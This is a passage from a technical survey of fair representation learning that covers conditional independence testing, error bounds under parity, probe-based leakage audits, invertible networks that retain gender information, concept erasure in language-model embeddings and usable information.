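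Equalised odds requires R and A to be independent given Y. R then carries no more information about A than Y does, so I(R;A) ≤ I(Y;A), but some leakage can remain. When X determines Y, R = Y satisfies this condition with no loss of relevance. When Y is noisy, some relevance must usually be given up. The count in the invented population is sufficient but violates equalised odds by 0.115 bits.

### Measuring dependence given the target

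When the target Y takes only a few values, we can average V[R,A] over those values, as Shi and colleagues do, without a new kind of measure. If V meets the independence and monotonicity requirements, this average gives the same guarantees for equalised odds as V gives for parity.

Two people in a sample rarely have the same value of a numerical target, such as income in dollars, so we can't compare people with equal Y. Instead, we can predict R and A from Y by regression and check whether the prediction errors are correlated. Shah and Peters (2018) base a test on this idea in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*.

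Uncorrelated errors don't prove independence, although correlated errors are evidence of dependence. In the hiring example, let R be 1 if the company hires the applicant. The covariance of R and A is 1/4 when Y = 1 and −1/4 when Y = 0, so the average covariance is zero, even though R determines A once Y is known.

The remedy is to weight the products by functions of Y. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, prove that R and A are independent given Y exactly when

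E[w(Y) (f(R) − E[f(R)|Y]) (g(A) − E[g(A)|Y])] = 0

for all functions f, g and w with finite variance. In the hiring example, setting w to 1 for Y = 1 and −1 for Y = 0 reveals the dependence.

Kernels make it possible to check all these functions together. Let r be the kernel function of R, k(R,·), minus its average given Y, and define a in the same way for A. For two independently drawn people, the kernel-based conditional independence (KCI) measure is

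KCI = E[k(Y,Y′) ⟨r,r′⟩ ⟨a,a′⟩],

where the angle brackets denote inner products. It resembles HSIC, but it first subtracts whatever Y predicts about each variable and then compares mainly people with similar Y. With Gaussian kernels it is zero exactly when R and A are independent given Y.

Fukumizu and colleagues handle the same cancellation differently. Their normalised measure also has a conditional version, but it requires pairing R or A with Y first. In the hiring example, the measure is zero without this pairing but detects the dependence when (R,Y) replaces R.

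For training, He and colleagues mention a variant called CIRCE, which is useful as a penalty but generally much worse as a test. It needs only one of the two conditional averages. If we choose the average of A given Y, we can estimate it once before training, because it doesn't depend on R.

### Why conditional independence is hard to test

To test ordinary independence, a statistician can shuffle the values of A among the records and see whether the measured dependence falls. Shuffling simulates independence whatever the distributions are. To test independence given Y, the statistician must shuffle A only among records with the same Y, which is impossible when Y is continuous because no two records share a value.

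Shah and Peters prove that no other method can fully replace the shuffle. If a test has at most a 5% chance of reporting dependence whenever R and A are independent given a continuous Y, it also has at most a 5% chance of reporting dependence when they are dependent given Y. This holds for every such distribution and any sample size, so the test is no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

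He et al. explain why with an example. Take the thirtieth decimal digit of Y, and let R and A each be this digit plus independent noise. R and A are independent given Y, because Y determines the digit. But to anyone who doesn't know to look at that digit, R and A seem strongly related and Y seems irrelevant. The sample looks the same as one in which R and A are related directly, so a test that rarely gives a false alarm when they are independent given Y can't detect the dependence when they are directly related.

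This happens because the sample can't rule out all the ways in which Y might encode the relationship, not because the dependent distributions are too close to independent ones. For bounded variables, Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions differ by at least 1/24 in total variation from every conditionally independent distribution.

The theorem applies only when the conditioning variable is continuous. With a yes-or-no Y, we can test independence within each class and combine the results, so equalised odds for "earns more than $50,000" is testable when R and A take finitely many values. Sufficiency can be harder to test than equalised odds because it requires independence given R, which is often continuous. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) makes this point about learned summaries, or embeddings, of a conditioning variable. A richer model can reveal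 information that an embedding has missed, but no test can reliably certify that none is missing.

This also matters when the target is a long text and equalised odds is checked using an embedding of it. R and A may be independent given the text but dependent given its embedding. In an experiment with generated text where conditional independence held exactly, every embedding tested in the paper biased the plain test.

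Useful tests therefore need assumptions. Shah and Peters's test mainly assumes that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, two equally good regressions, and R and A scaled to variance 1, each error should be well below 0.01. If both regressions miss the same effect of Y, it remains in both sets of residuals and looks like dependence.

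He and colleagues trace the difficulty of kernel tests to the same source, the need to estimate conditional averages. If the true averages were known, a simple threshold on KCI would give a valid test that detects any dependence given enough data. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) describes the estimates as slow to converge. Kernel tests therefore raise too many false alarms, although they cover many kinds of dependence.

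These errors also affect a training penalty. If the regression misses part of the relationship between Y and A, the residuals of A still depend on Y. Training then penalises R for containing information about Y that equalised odds would allow.

### A design for equalised odds

Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, look for the representation with the highest relevance under equalised odds. They assume that A and X are independent given Y. For example, gender (A) might be related to a scan (X) only through a disease (Y). Under this assumption, every representation computed from X satisfies equalised odds, so the requirement rules out no representations.

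A second requirement does restrict R: for every value r, the distribution of A given R = r must be close to the overall distribution of A. When the permitted difference between these distributions is small, mutual information is approximately quadratic in the difference. The design problem then has a simple approximate solution based on the singular values of a matrix, at least when A has two values.

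Suppose Y and A are fair bits that agree 90% of the time. Then

P(A = 1 | R = r) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(Y = 1 | R = r).

If R can change the probability of A by at most 0.04, it can change the probability of Y by at most 0.05. The maximum relevance is then 0.0072 bits, with a leakage of 0.0046 bits. For small changes, the ratio of relevance to leakage at this maximum is about 1/0.8², or 1.56, and it would be higher if Y and A were less closely related.

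The solution is convenient where the assumption holds, but it doesn't show how to achieve equalised odds when X contains other information about A. In the *Adult* data, for instance, the "relationship" column reveals gender even among people with the same income.

### Bounds on prediction errors

A loss of relevance measured in bits doesn't translate directly into wrong decisions, but Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove a bound on error rates in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a yes-or-no prediction satisfies parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

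Suppose that the rule selects the same share q of each group, and that the base rates are b₀ and b₁. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate, so the two error rates are at least |q − b₀| and |q − b₁|. These add up to at least |b₀ − b₁|, so at least one group has an error rate of |b₀ − b₁|/2 or more.

In the two-bit example, the base rates are 0 and 0.5. Predicting B gives an error rate of 50% for A = 0 and zero for A = 1, so the sum of the two meets the bound. Predicting 0 for everyone swaps the two error rates and leaves their sum unchanged, even though B carries 0.311 bits of information about the target and a constant carries none. Predicting 1 for a random half of the people with B = 1 gives both groups an error rate of 25%, which meets the bound on the worse group's error.

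Zhao and Gordon extend the bound to approximate parity by subtracting the difference in selection rates. They also state a version for representations, which subtracts the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of R, since no rule based on R can have a larger difference in selection rates.

In their version of the *Adult* data, the base rates differ by 19.7 percentage points, so under parity the error rates add up to at least 0.197. By the identity, the minimum loss of relevance is 0.037 bits. The actual sums are much higher than the bound. Without any fairness penalty, their network's error rates added up to 0.275. With the strongest penalty, they added up to 0.360. The selection rates then differed by 0.028, which lowers the bound to 0.169.

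The bound is low because it does not account for noise in the target. In the population of 200, it requires a total of at least 0.18 under parity, but the best unconstrained rule already has a total of 0.60, and the degree rule has 0.70. The bound is most informative when X predicts Y almost perfectly.

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves sharp bounds on error for numerical targets. A simple version uses only group averages. If men earn $50,000 on average and women $40,000, parity requires the same average prediction for both, so the two groups' average absolute errors add up to at least $10,000.

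Parity doesn't guarantee equal error rates either, for example with the prediction B. Zhao and Gordon prove that the difference in error rates is limited by the noise in the two groups, the distance between the groups' input distributions, and the disagreement between the groups' best decision rules. If we treat R = B as the input, the first two are zero. But the best rule is to predict 0 in one group and B in the other, so the rules disagree half the time and the error rates can differ by 50 percentage points.

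*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses equal error rates as an alternative to parity because of this trade-off. Its method matches the groups' representations within each class of Y, which corresponds to equalised odds.

### When training and test data share a distribution

Some researchers use fair representations to try to improve predictions for a disadvantaged group, for example in medical diagnosis. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can't work if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

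They divide the input into features caused by the condition to be predicted, such as a skin lesion, and features caused by the sensitive variable, such as skin pigmentation. They call a fair representation "effective" if it removes sensitive information that ordinary training would have kept, and "harmless" if it keeps all the information about Y in the test inputs. The argument has three steps:

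- Ideal ordinary training keeps the sensitive features only if they help predict Y. A fair representation can therefore be effective only if they help in the training data.
- A fair representation discards the sensitive features. It can therefore be harmless only if they don't help in the test data.
- If both sets of data have the same distribution, these conditions contradict each other.

The two-bit example fits this pattern. Ideal training produces Y, which leaks 0.311 bits about the sensitive variable. Replacing Y with B removes the leak but reduces relevance by 0.5 bits.

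The first step describes an ideal. A real network may keep sensitive features that are unrelated to Y, and these can be removed without losing relevance. The second step needs an assumption that excludes exact cancellations. If Y records whether A and B differ, then R = Y is sufficient and statistically independent of A, even though its value depends on A's. If a network had kept both bits, which reveal A completely, replacing them with R would remove all information about A without losing relevance. For a yes-or-no target, the exact condition for a conflict is still that the score depends statistically on A.

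The practical conclusion still holds despite these exceptions, because the best predictor based on R can't be better than the best one based on X. With limited data, discarding features might still help by reducing overfitting, but Jones and colleagues found no sign of this in experiments on five medical image datasets, which covered eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive variable. When the training and test data matched, adversarial training left accuracy about the same or lower for both groups in every combination.

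### When parity is the aim, or the data will change

These arguments do not apply to someone who wants parity for its own sake. Jones and colleagues treat enforcing equality between groups as a separate aim from maximising each group's accuracy, and take no position on which is legitimate. A university may want equal admission rates, or a data holder may have promised not to reveal gender. Meeting such an aim means giving up some relevance, and the bounds help to estimate how much. The loss can be hard to justify in medicine, where equality may come from worse diagnoses for one group or for everybody, known as "levelling down".

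Another reason to remove A is that its relationship with Y may disappear once the model is in use. Suppose the company in the two-bit example starts hiring every qualified applicant, so that Y = B. The old sufficient representation, which is 1 only when A and B are both 1, drops from 0.811 bits of relevance to 0.311, while B rises from 0.311 bits to 1.

A predictor trained on the old records doesn't automatically benefit from the extra information. In those records, the company hired only half of the people with B = 1, so the predictor gives all of them a 50% score. Someone has to collect new records or change the threshold before decisions improve.

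Jones and colleagues corrupted one group's training data and then tested on uncorrupted data. Adversarial training helped that group when they had corrupted its images and the images also clearly revealed group membership. It helped little when they had corrupted the labels or removed records to change how common the disease was. When group membership was hard to recognise, adversarial training made predictions considerably worse for both groups, possibly because features related to the group are then harder to separate from those related to the disease.

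How easily a classifier can recognise the group varies widely. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports AUCs from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays.

It is hard to check in advance whether removing A will help. A realistic test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, but as Jones and colleagues point out, someone who had unbiased data could train on them instead. Jones and Glocker call a related problem "no fair lunch", meaning that every method for reducing bias assumes something about what caused the patterns in the data and which of those causes are unfair.

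In the hiring example, if the company instead starts hiring everyone with A = 1 and nobody else, B becomes useless for predicting who is hired, while the old sufficient representation still has a relevance of 0.311 bits. The same training data are compatible with both futures, so choosing a representation requires knowing how the company makes its decisions.

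## What trained representations keep and leak

Most experiments on fair representations train only a predictor of Y on the finished representation. They report its accuracy and its ΔDP, the largest difference between groups in how often they receive a given prediction. A ΔDP of zero means that this predictor satisfies demographic parity. Measuring leakage directly requires a probe, a separate predictor trained to recover A from R(X).

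### Simulations with distance covariance

Zhou and colleagues first tested their method on simulated data with 50 independent standard normal inputs. They trained on 10,000 records, tested on 1,000 and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Each representation had 8 components, and they used logistic regression to predict Y from it. They varied α, the weight on relevance, from 0.1 to 1.

In the first simulation, Y and A depend on different inputs. The error rate and ΔDP were about the same as for an ordinary neural network, and neither changed much with α. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method achieves both aims when Y and A are independent, but this experiment can't show whether it removed A. The logistic regression is fitted to predict Y, and information about A doesn't help with that here, so ΔDP can be low even if the representation contains a lot of information about A. ΔDP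 was low even at α = 1, where the objective has no leakage term.

In the second simulation, Y and A share some inputs. In the linear version, the log-odds of Y are X₁ + 2X₂ − 4X₃ + X₄ + 2X₅ + 1, and those of A are X₄ + 2X₅ + X₆ − 1. Their correlation is 0.40, so subtracting the part that correlates with A's log-odds removes only 16% of the variance in Y's log-odds. A linear representation can therefore drop A completely and still predict Y well. As α rose, the error rate fell and ΔDP grew, though ΔDP almost always stayed below that of the ordinary network. In the nonlinear version, ΔDP also rose and fell with the distance covariance between R(X) and A. This makes distance covariance a reasonable guide to how this type of predictor will behave, though it does not bound what other predictors can do.

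### Comparisons on real data

Zhou and colleagues then tested their method on *Adult*, with gender as the sensitive variable, and Heritage Health, a dataset of more than 60,000 patients. In Heritage Health, the target is whether a patient's Charlson index, a score for other illnesses, is above zero, and the sensitive variable is age, in eight groups. They compared their method with LAFTR, which uses an adversary; FCRL, which uses a bound on mutual information; and Dist-Fair, which also trains the representation to reconstruct its input. On both datasets, their method was more accurate at the same ΔDP. LAFTR lost a lot of accuracy on Heritage Health, and changing Dist-Fair's fairness weight had little effect on its results.

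These results compare fairness methods with each other. The evidence that fair representations improve on ordinary training is weaker. Jones and colleagues cite four benchmark studies from 2021 to 2023 that found no consistent improvement when the test data resembled the training data.

The third dataset, Bias-in-Bios, contains about 393,000 online biographies of people in 28 professions. The target is profession and the sensitive variable is gender. Zhou and colleagues removed words that indicate gender, then used BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn each biography into 768 numbers, called an embedding. They left BERT unchanged and trained a representation on top of it, followed by a logistic regression.

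Their fairness score here is called GAP. For each profession, it takes the share of women whom the classifier assigns correctly and subtracts the same share for men. GAP is the root mean square of these differences over all professions. These are the averages over five runs, with α = 0.5 for the method of Zhou and colleagues:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | GAP (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.10 | 16.30 |
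| Zhou and colleagues | 80.38 | 12.74 |
| SUP | 79.26 | 15.66 |
| INLP | 74.33 | 7.86 |
| AdvEns | 60.15 | 6.10 |

SUP subtracts a linear representation of gender from the embedding. INLP repeatedly finds directions that predict gender and projects them out. AdvEns trains against an ensemble of adversaries.

The new method beats SUP on both scores. The comparison with INLP is less clear, because INLP halves the GAP while the new method removes less than a quarter of it. Per point of accuracy lost, the new method reduces the GAP by 4.9 points, INLP by 1.2 and AdvEns by 0.5. But these ratios make a method that stops early look better, since the first reductions in the GAP usually lower accuracy the least.

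GAP is also closer to equalised odds than to demographic parity, because it compares people within the same profession. The training objective penalises dependence on gender overall, so even zero leakage wouldn't guarantee a GAP of zero.

As further evidence that the method removes gender, Zhou and colleagues plot the embeddings for painters and accountants in two dimensions. Men and women form separate clusters in the original embeddings and mix after training. They also find that at α = 0.5 the gap for a profession no longer correlates with its share of women. Neither result rules out leakage, because a two-dimensional plot can hide a pattern in the 768-dimensional embeddings, and the correlation can vanish while large gaps remain, as they did here. Zhou and colleagues don't report a probe for gender, which would have been a more direct test.

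### Penalties on predictions

Liu and colleagues compared their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty with four others in December 2025. These are their results for *Adult* with gender as the sensitive variable, averaged over ten splits of the data. The last column is the change in the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, compared with no penalty:

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | ΔDP (percentage points) | Change in true positive gap |
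|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.63 | 16.52 | – |
| Difference in average prediction | 82.42 | 1.29 | +139% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 81.90 | 2.47 | +108% |
| HSIC | 82.89 | 2.66 | +119% |
| Mutual information | 81.81 | 0.71 | +48% |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.31 | 2.42 | −73% |

Mutual information gave the lowest ΔDP and the lowest accuracy. Each row shows a single setting of a penalty's weight, so the fairest comparisons are between rows with a similar ΔDP. Among the three penalties with a ΔDP of about 2.5 points, Cauchy-Schwarz was the most accurate, 0.4 points ahead of HSIC.

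The last column shows a larger difference. Far more men than women in *Adult* have a high income, so a rule that selects equal shares of men and women tends to find a larger share of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men. Four of the penalties widened the gap between these two shares in this way, while Cauchy-Schwarz narrowed it. This contrast did not hold with race as the sensitive variable, where all five penalties narrowed the gap.

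All these scores describe the model's own predictions, not what its hidden layers reveal about gender.

### Testing against an adversary

Luo and colleagues tested what later users can do with a representation. Their October 2025 method takes a confidence level, which they set at 90%, and a limit on ΔDP for every later predictor. If a representation fails the held-out adversary test described earlier, the method returns no solution.

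The method was trained 20 times for each setting on *Adult*, on Californian income data and on Heritage Health. For *Adult*, the limits ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points. The method stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time and returned a solution at least 90% of the time.

Luo and colleagues tuned six earlier methods to meet the same limits on validation data, but most of the methods often exceeded them on test data. They failed more often when the later task was to predict the sensitive variable itself. On Heritage Health, some also failed more often when the later task was to predict age instead of the Charlson index. Passing a fairness test with one target is therefore weak evidence that a representation will pass with another.

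FARE, one of the earlier methods, did stay within the limits on all three datasets. Because its representation can take only finitely many values, FARE can certify an upper bound from samples. But the certified bounds were often several times larger than the limits Luo and colleagues wanted.

Twenty trials are too few to confirm a 90% success rate. Even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

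### Stronger probes

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, tested finished representations for leakage much more thoroughly than most earlier studies had. They trained eight methods on six datasets, with eleven values of the fairness weight, and repeated this for 15 splits of the data. They then probed the representations with AutoML software, which searches automatically through many types of classifier and their settings, rather than with one or two hand-picked classifiers. In total, they fitted about 225,000 models for the representations and 110,000 for the probes.

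The methods performed about equally well when judged by their predictions of Y, and a higher fairness weight generally made those predictions fairer. But the probes found differences in the representations. Four methods add random noise or round their representations to a few values, and when the fairness weight was high, the probes recovered the sensitive variable little better than chance. The other four methods are deterministic and don't round. The probes recovered the sensitive variable from their representations well above chance at many settings, and at every setting for some of these methods.

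One of the deterministic methods trains against an adversary, much like LAFTR. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, its predictions could be fair even though its representations still revealed the sensitive variable. Cerrato and colleagues suggest this can happen because, when Y and A are related, a predictor that is bad at predicting Y will also have a low ΔDP, whatever the representation contains.

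### Why a deterministic network may remove nothing

A network is one-to-one if different inputs always produce different outputs. Such a network's output leaks exactly as much as its input, because one-to-one maps leave every monotone measure unchanged. Cerrato and colleagues prove this for mutual information. Their theorem covers networks whose activations, the functions applied to each number between layers, are sigmoid or tanh. They note that it extends to leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small constant.

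They also state that the result holds when the representation has fewer numbers than the input. That isn't true in general. In the invented population, the count turns two columns into one number and merges the people who have only a degree with those who only work long hours. But such merging is fragile. Suppose the network gives the degree a weight of 1.01 instead of 1:

| Degree | Long hours | Count | Representation | Share of men |
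|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 2.01 | 80% |
| yes | no | 1 | 1.01 | 20% |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 20% |

All four records now have different values, so anyone who knows the table can guess gender correctly for 80% of people, compared with 65% from the count. The mutual information with gender doubles from 0.14 to 0.28 bits, and it is 0.28 bits for every weight on the degree except 1 and −1.

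The leakage is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient doesn't show which way to move the weight. The gradient of distance covariance does, because distance covariance treats 1 and 1.01 as nearly the same, but for the same reason it barely reflects the information that remains.

A weak probe also fails to detect it. A logistic regression on this representation predicts "man" for every value above 1.005 and classifies exactly half of the people correctly. It misclassifies most people in the two middle groups, and these errors offset its correct predictions in the other two. A decision tree that splits at 0.5, 1.005 and 1.5 classifies 80% correctly.

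The same thing happens whenever the inputs have finitely many possible values, because two different records get the same output only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, and trained weights almost never do. Every column of *Adult* contains either categories or whole numbers, so the linear map from 106 inputs to 8 numbers that Zhou and colleagues train on it almost certainly keeps all the information about gender in those inputs. With continuous inputs, the map would have to give some different records the same output, because no linear map from 106 dimensions to 8 is one-to-one.

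The network for Bias-in-Bios has three layers, each with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, and leaky ReLU between them. It is one-to-one if its three weight matrices are invertible. A matrix with random starting values is invertible with probability 1, and training is very unlikely to make it non-invertible. Someone who knows the weights can then recover the original BERT embedding, with everything it reveals about gender, by working backward through the layers. They would subtract each layer's constants, multiply by the inverse of its weight matrix, and multiply negative numbers by 5 wherever a leaky ReLU needs to be reversed. So the drop in GAP from 16.30 to 12.74 probably came from rearranging the information about gender rather than deleting it.

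Computers round numbers, so a network can lose some information by squeezing it into the last few digits, but deliberate rounding is more reliable. If the representation in the table is rounded to one decimal place, 1.01 becomes 1.0 and the leakage falls back to that of the count. Random noise much larger than 0.01 has nearly the same effect. This fits the probe results, including those for a method that rounds without adding noise.

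Ordinary ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so it can map different inputs to the same output, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. But when Cerrato and colleagues used adversarial training on a network with ReLU, the network didn't consistently remove the sensitive information. The training objective also has to make the network remove it.

*Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) combines rounding and noise by using neurons that output 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. This lets us calculate the mutual information between a neuron and the sensitive variable A instead of estimating a bound. But two neurons can each be independent of A and still reveal it together, like the coin tosses in the earlier example, so checking neurons one at a time isn't enough.

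### Erasing a concept from language-model embeddings

Language model researchers call this problem concept erasure. They try to remove one concept, such as gender, from an embedding while keeping the rest. The best-understood methods are linear. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes one called LEACE, which has an exact formula and provably prevents every linear probe from recovering the concept. Nonlinear probes can still recover it.

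*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects embeddings onto fewer dimensions, choosing the projection so that the groups' distributions match. The fewer dimensions it keeps, the harder the concept is to recover, and in some settings probes fall to near chance. One of its tests uses GloVe, which assigns a fixed vector to each word in its vocabulary. The finite-input problem is practical to exploit there, because anyone who has the projection can apply it to the whole vocabulary and then look up which word a projected vector came from. A probe that has to generalise to unseen words wouldn't detect this leak.

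*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) uses kernels to detect nonlinear dependence and removes it in repeated steps. It tracks how much usefulness an embedding loses as erasure proceeds. Earlier work had mostly reported single points on this trade-off. The trade-off was better for embeddings from more capable language models, apparently because those embeddings keep the concept more separate from other information.

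Simai and colleagues report an even better trade-off on Bias-in-Bios with BERT, although their method doesn't use the profession labels during training. An encoder computes R(X) from the embedding X, and a decoder reconstructs X from R(X) and A together. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between R(X) and A. Since the decoder receives A separately, R(X) doesn't need to contain it. The decoder can also convert an embedding to a different value of A by reconstructing it with that value.

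They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and R(X) is independent of A, then no other deterministic representation independent of A contains more information about X. For variables with finitely many values, the proof is short:

I(X;R(X)) = H(R(X)) = H(R(X)|A) = H(X|A).

The first step holds because R(X) is a function of X, the second because R(X) is independent of A, and the third because X and R(X) determine each other once A is known. The first two steps also hold for any other representation independent of A, but its entropy given A can't exceed H(X|A).

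The two conditions are hard to meet together. In Bias-in-Bios, some professions have many more women than others, so a representation that reveals the profession can't be independent of gender. Simai and colleagues assume that X is a reversible combination of A and other information independent of A. X must therefore determine A, which it doesn't in the invented population. They call the assumption idealised, though small violations of it did only a little damage in a simulation.

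Their choice of measures is also debatable. They reject HSIC as a measure for keeping information but accept it for removing information, because it is zero if and only if the variables are independent. But training on a finite sample leaves HSIC above zero, and a nonzero value doesn't limit how much a later user can recover. They acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover the training procedure, so the evidence that gender has been removed comes from dependence tests on held-out data and from nonlinear probes.

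### Usable information

A probe's score depends on both the representation and the probe. In 2020, Yilun Xu and others turned this into a definition. Choose a family F of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Let H_F(W) be the lowest average log loss that a member of F can achieve when predicting W without seeing R, and let H_F(W|R) be the lowest when it does see R. The usable information is

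I_F(R→W) = H_F(W) − H_F(W|R).

If F contains every possible predictor, this quantity equals mutual information. If F is smaller but still includes every constant prediction, the quantity cannot exceed mutual information, and it is the lower bound that a perfectly trained adversary from F would reach. When F is simple, it is also much easier to estimate than mutual information, because one only has to fit a predictor from F and measure its loss on new data.

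Applying a function to a representation can increase its usable information. In the earlier example, where R is 5 for every man and 0 or 10 for every woman, R contains zero usable information about gender for logistic regressions. Replacing R with its distance from 5 gives every man a 0 and every woman a 5, which raises the usable information to 1 bit.

Xu and others intended their measure to increase when processing makes information easier to use. An encrypted message contains the same mutual information as the original text, but most readers can use only the decrypted version. Similarly, a neural network adds no mutual information about an image as it processes it, but its later layers make the content much easier to extract. A measure that satisfies monotonicity can't increase with processing, so it can't capture such gains.

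Giving such credit makes sense for relevance. In the earlier example where Y depends only on |X|, both X and the rank by |X| are sufficient, but a logistic regression can use only the rank. The rank is therefore more useful to someone who plans to use logistic regression, and it has more usable information.

This needn't weaken the guarantee of sufficiency either. Suppose Y is a yes-or-no variable and F is the family of logistic regressions. Then

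I_F(R(X)→Y) ≤ I(R(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

If R(X) can be the log-odds of the score, a logistic regression on it makes the best possible predictions, and all three quantities are equal. Every representation that maximises usable relevance then reaches I(X;Y), so it is sufficient. Training a network with a cross-entropy loss and a logistic regression as its last layer maximises usable relevance. The only sufficient representations that no longer maximise it are those a logistic regression can't use, such as X in the example.

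The same property is dangerous when the goal is to prevent leakage, because an encoder can reduce the usable information about A to zero by rearranging it into a form that F can't read. A later user with a larger predictor family can read it again. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned that later users may recover a protected attribute if their models are more powerful than those used to hide it. A certification that a representation is fair can therefore become invalid when better predictors appear.

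A limit on usable leakage does apply to some users. If a user processes R with a function h, and every member of F applied after h is still a member of F, then I_F(h(R)→A) ≤ I_F(R→A). When F is the set of logistic regressions, this guarantee covers users who take weighted sums of the representation's components before fitting a logistic regression to recover A. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who first squares a component.

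Even when all later users are linear, the limit doesn't ensure equal selection rates. For a yes-or-no A, the usable leakage to logistic regressions is zero exactly when both groups have the same average representation. Log loss is convex in the regression's weights, so the constant prediction is best if and only if the loss has zero slope there, and that slope is proportional to the covariance between R and A. But groups with equal averages can still be selected at different rates. In the example with 5, 0 and 10, a bank that selects everyone with a value above 7 accepts half of the women and none of the men. The same cut also guesses gender correctly for 75% of people. Training a logistic regression to predict gender wouldn't produce this cut, because confident mistakes about the women at 0 would add too much log loss.
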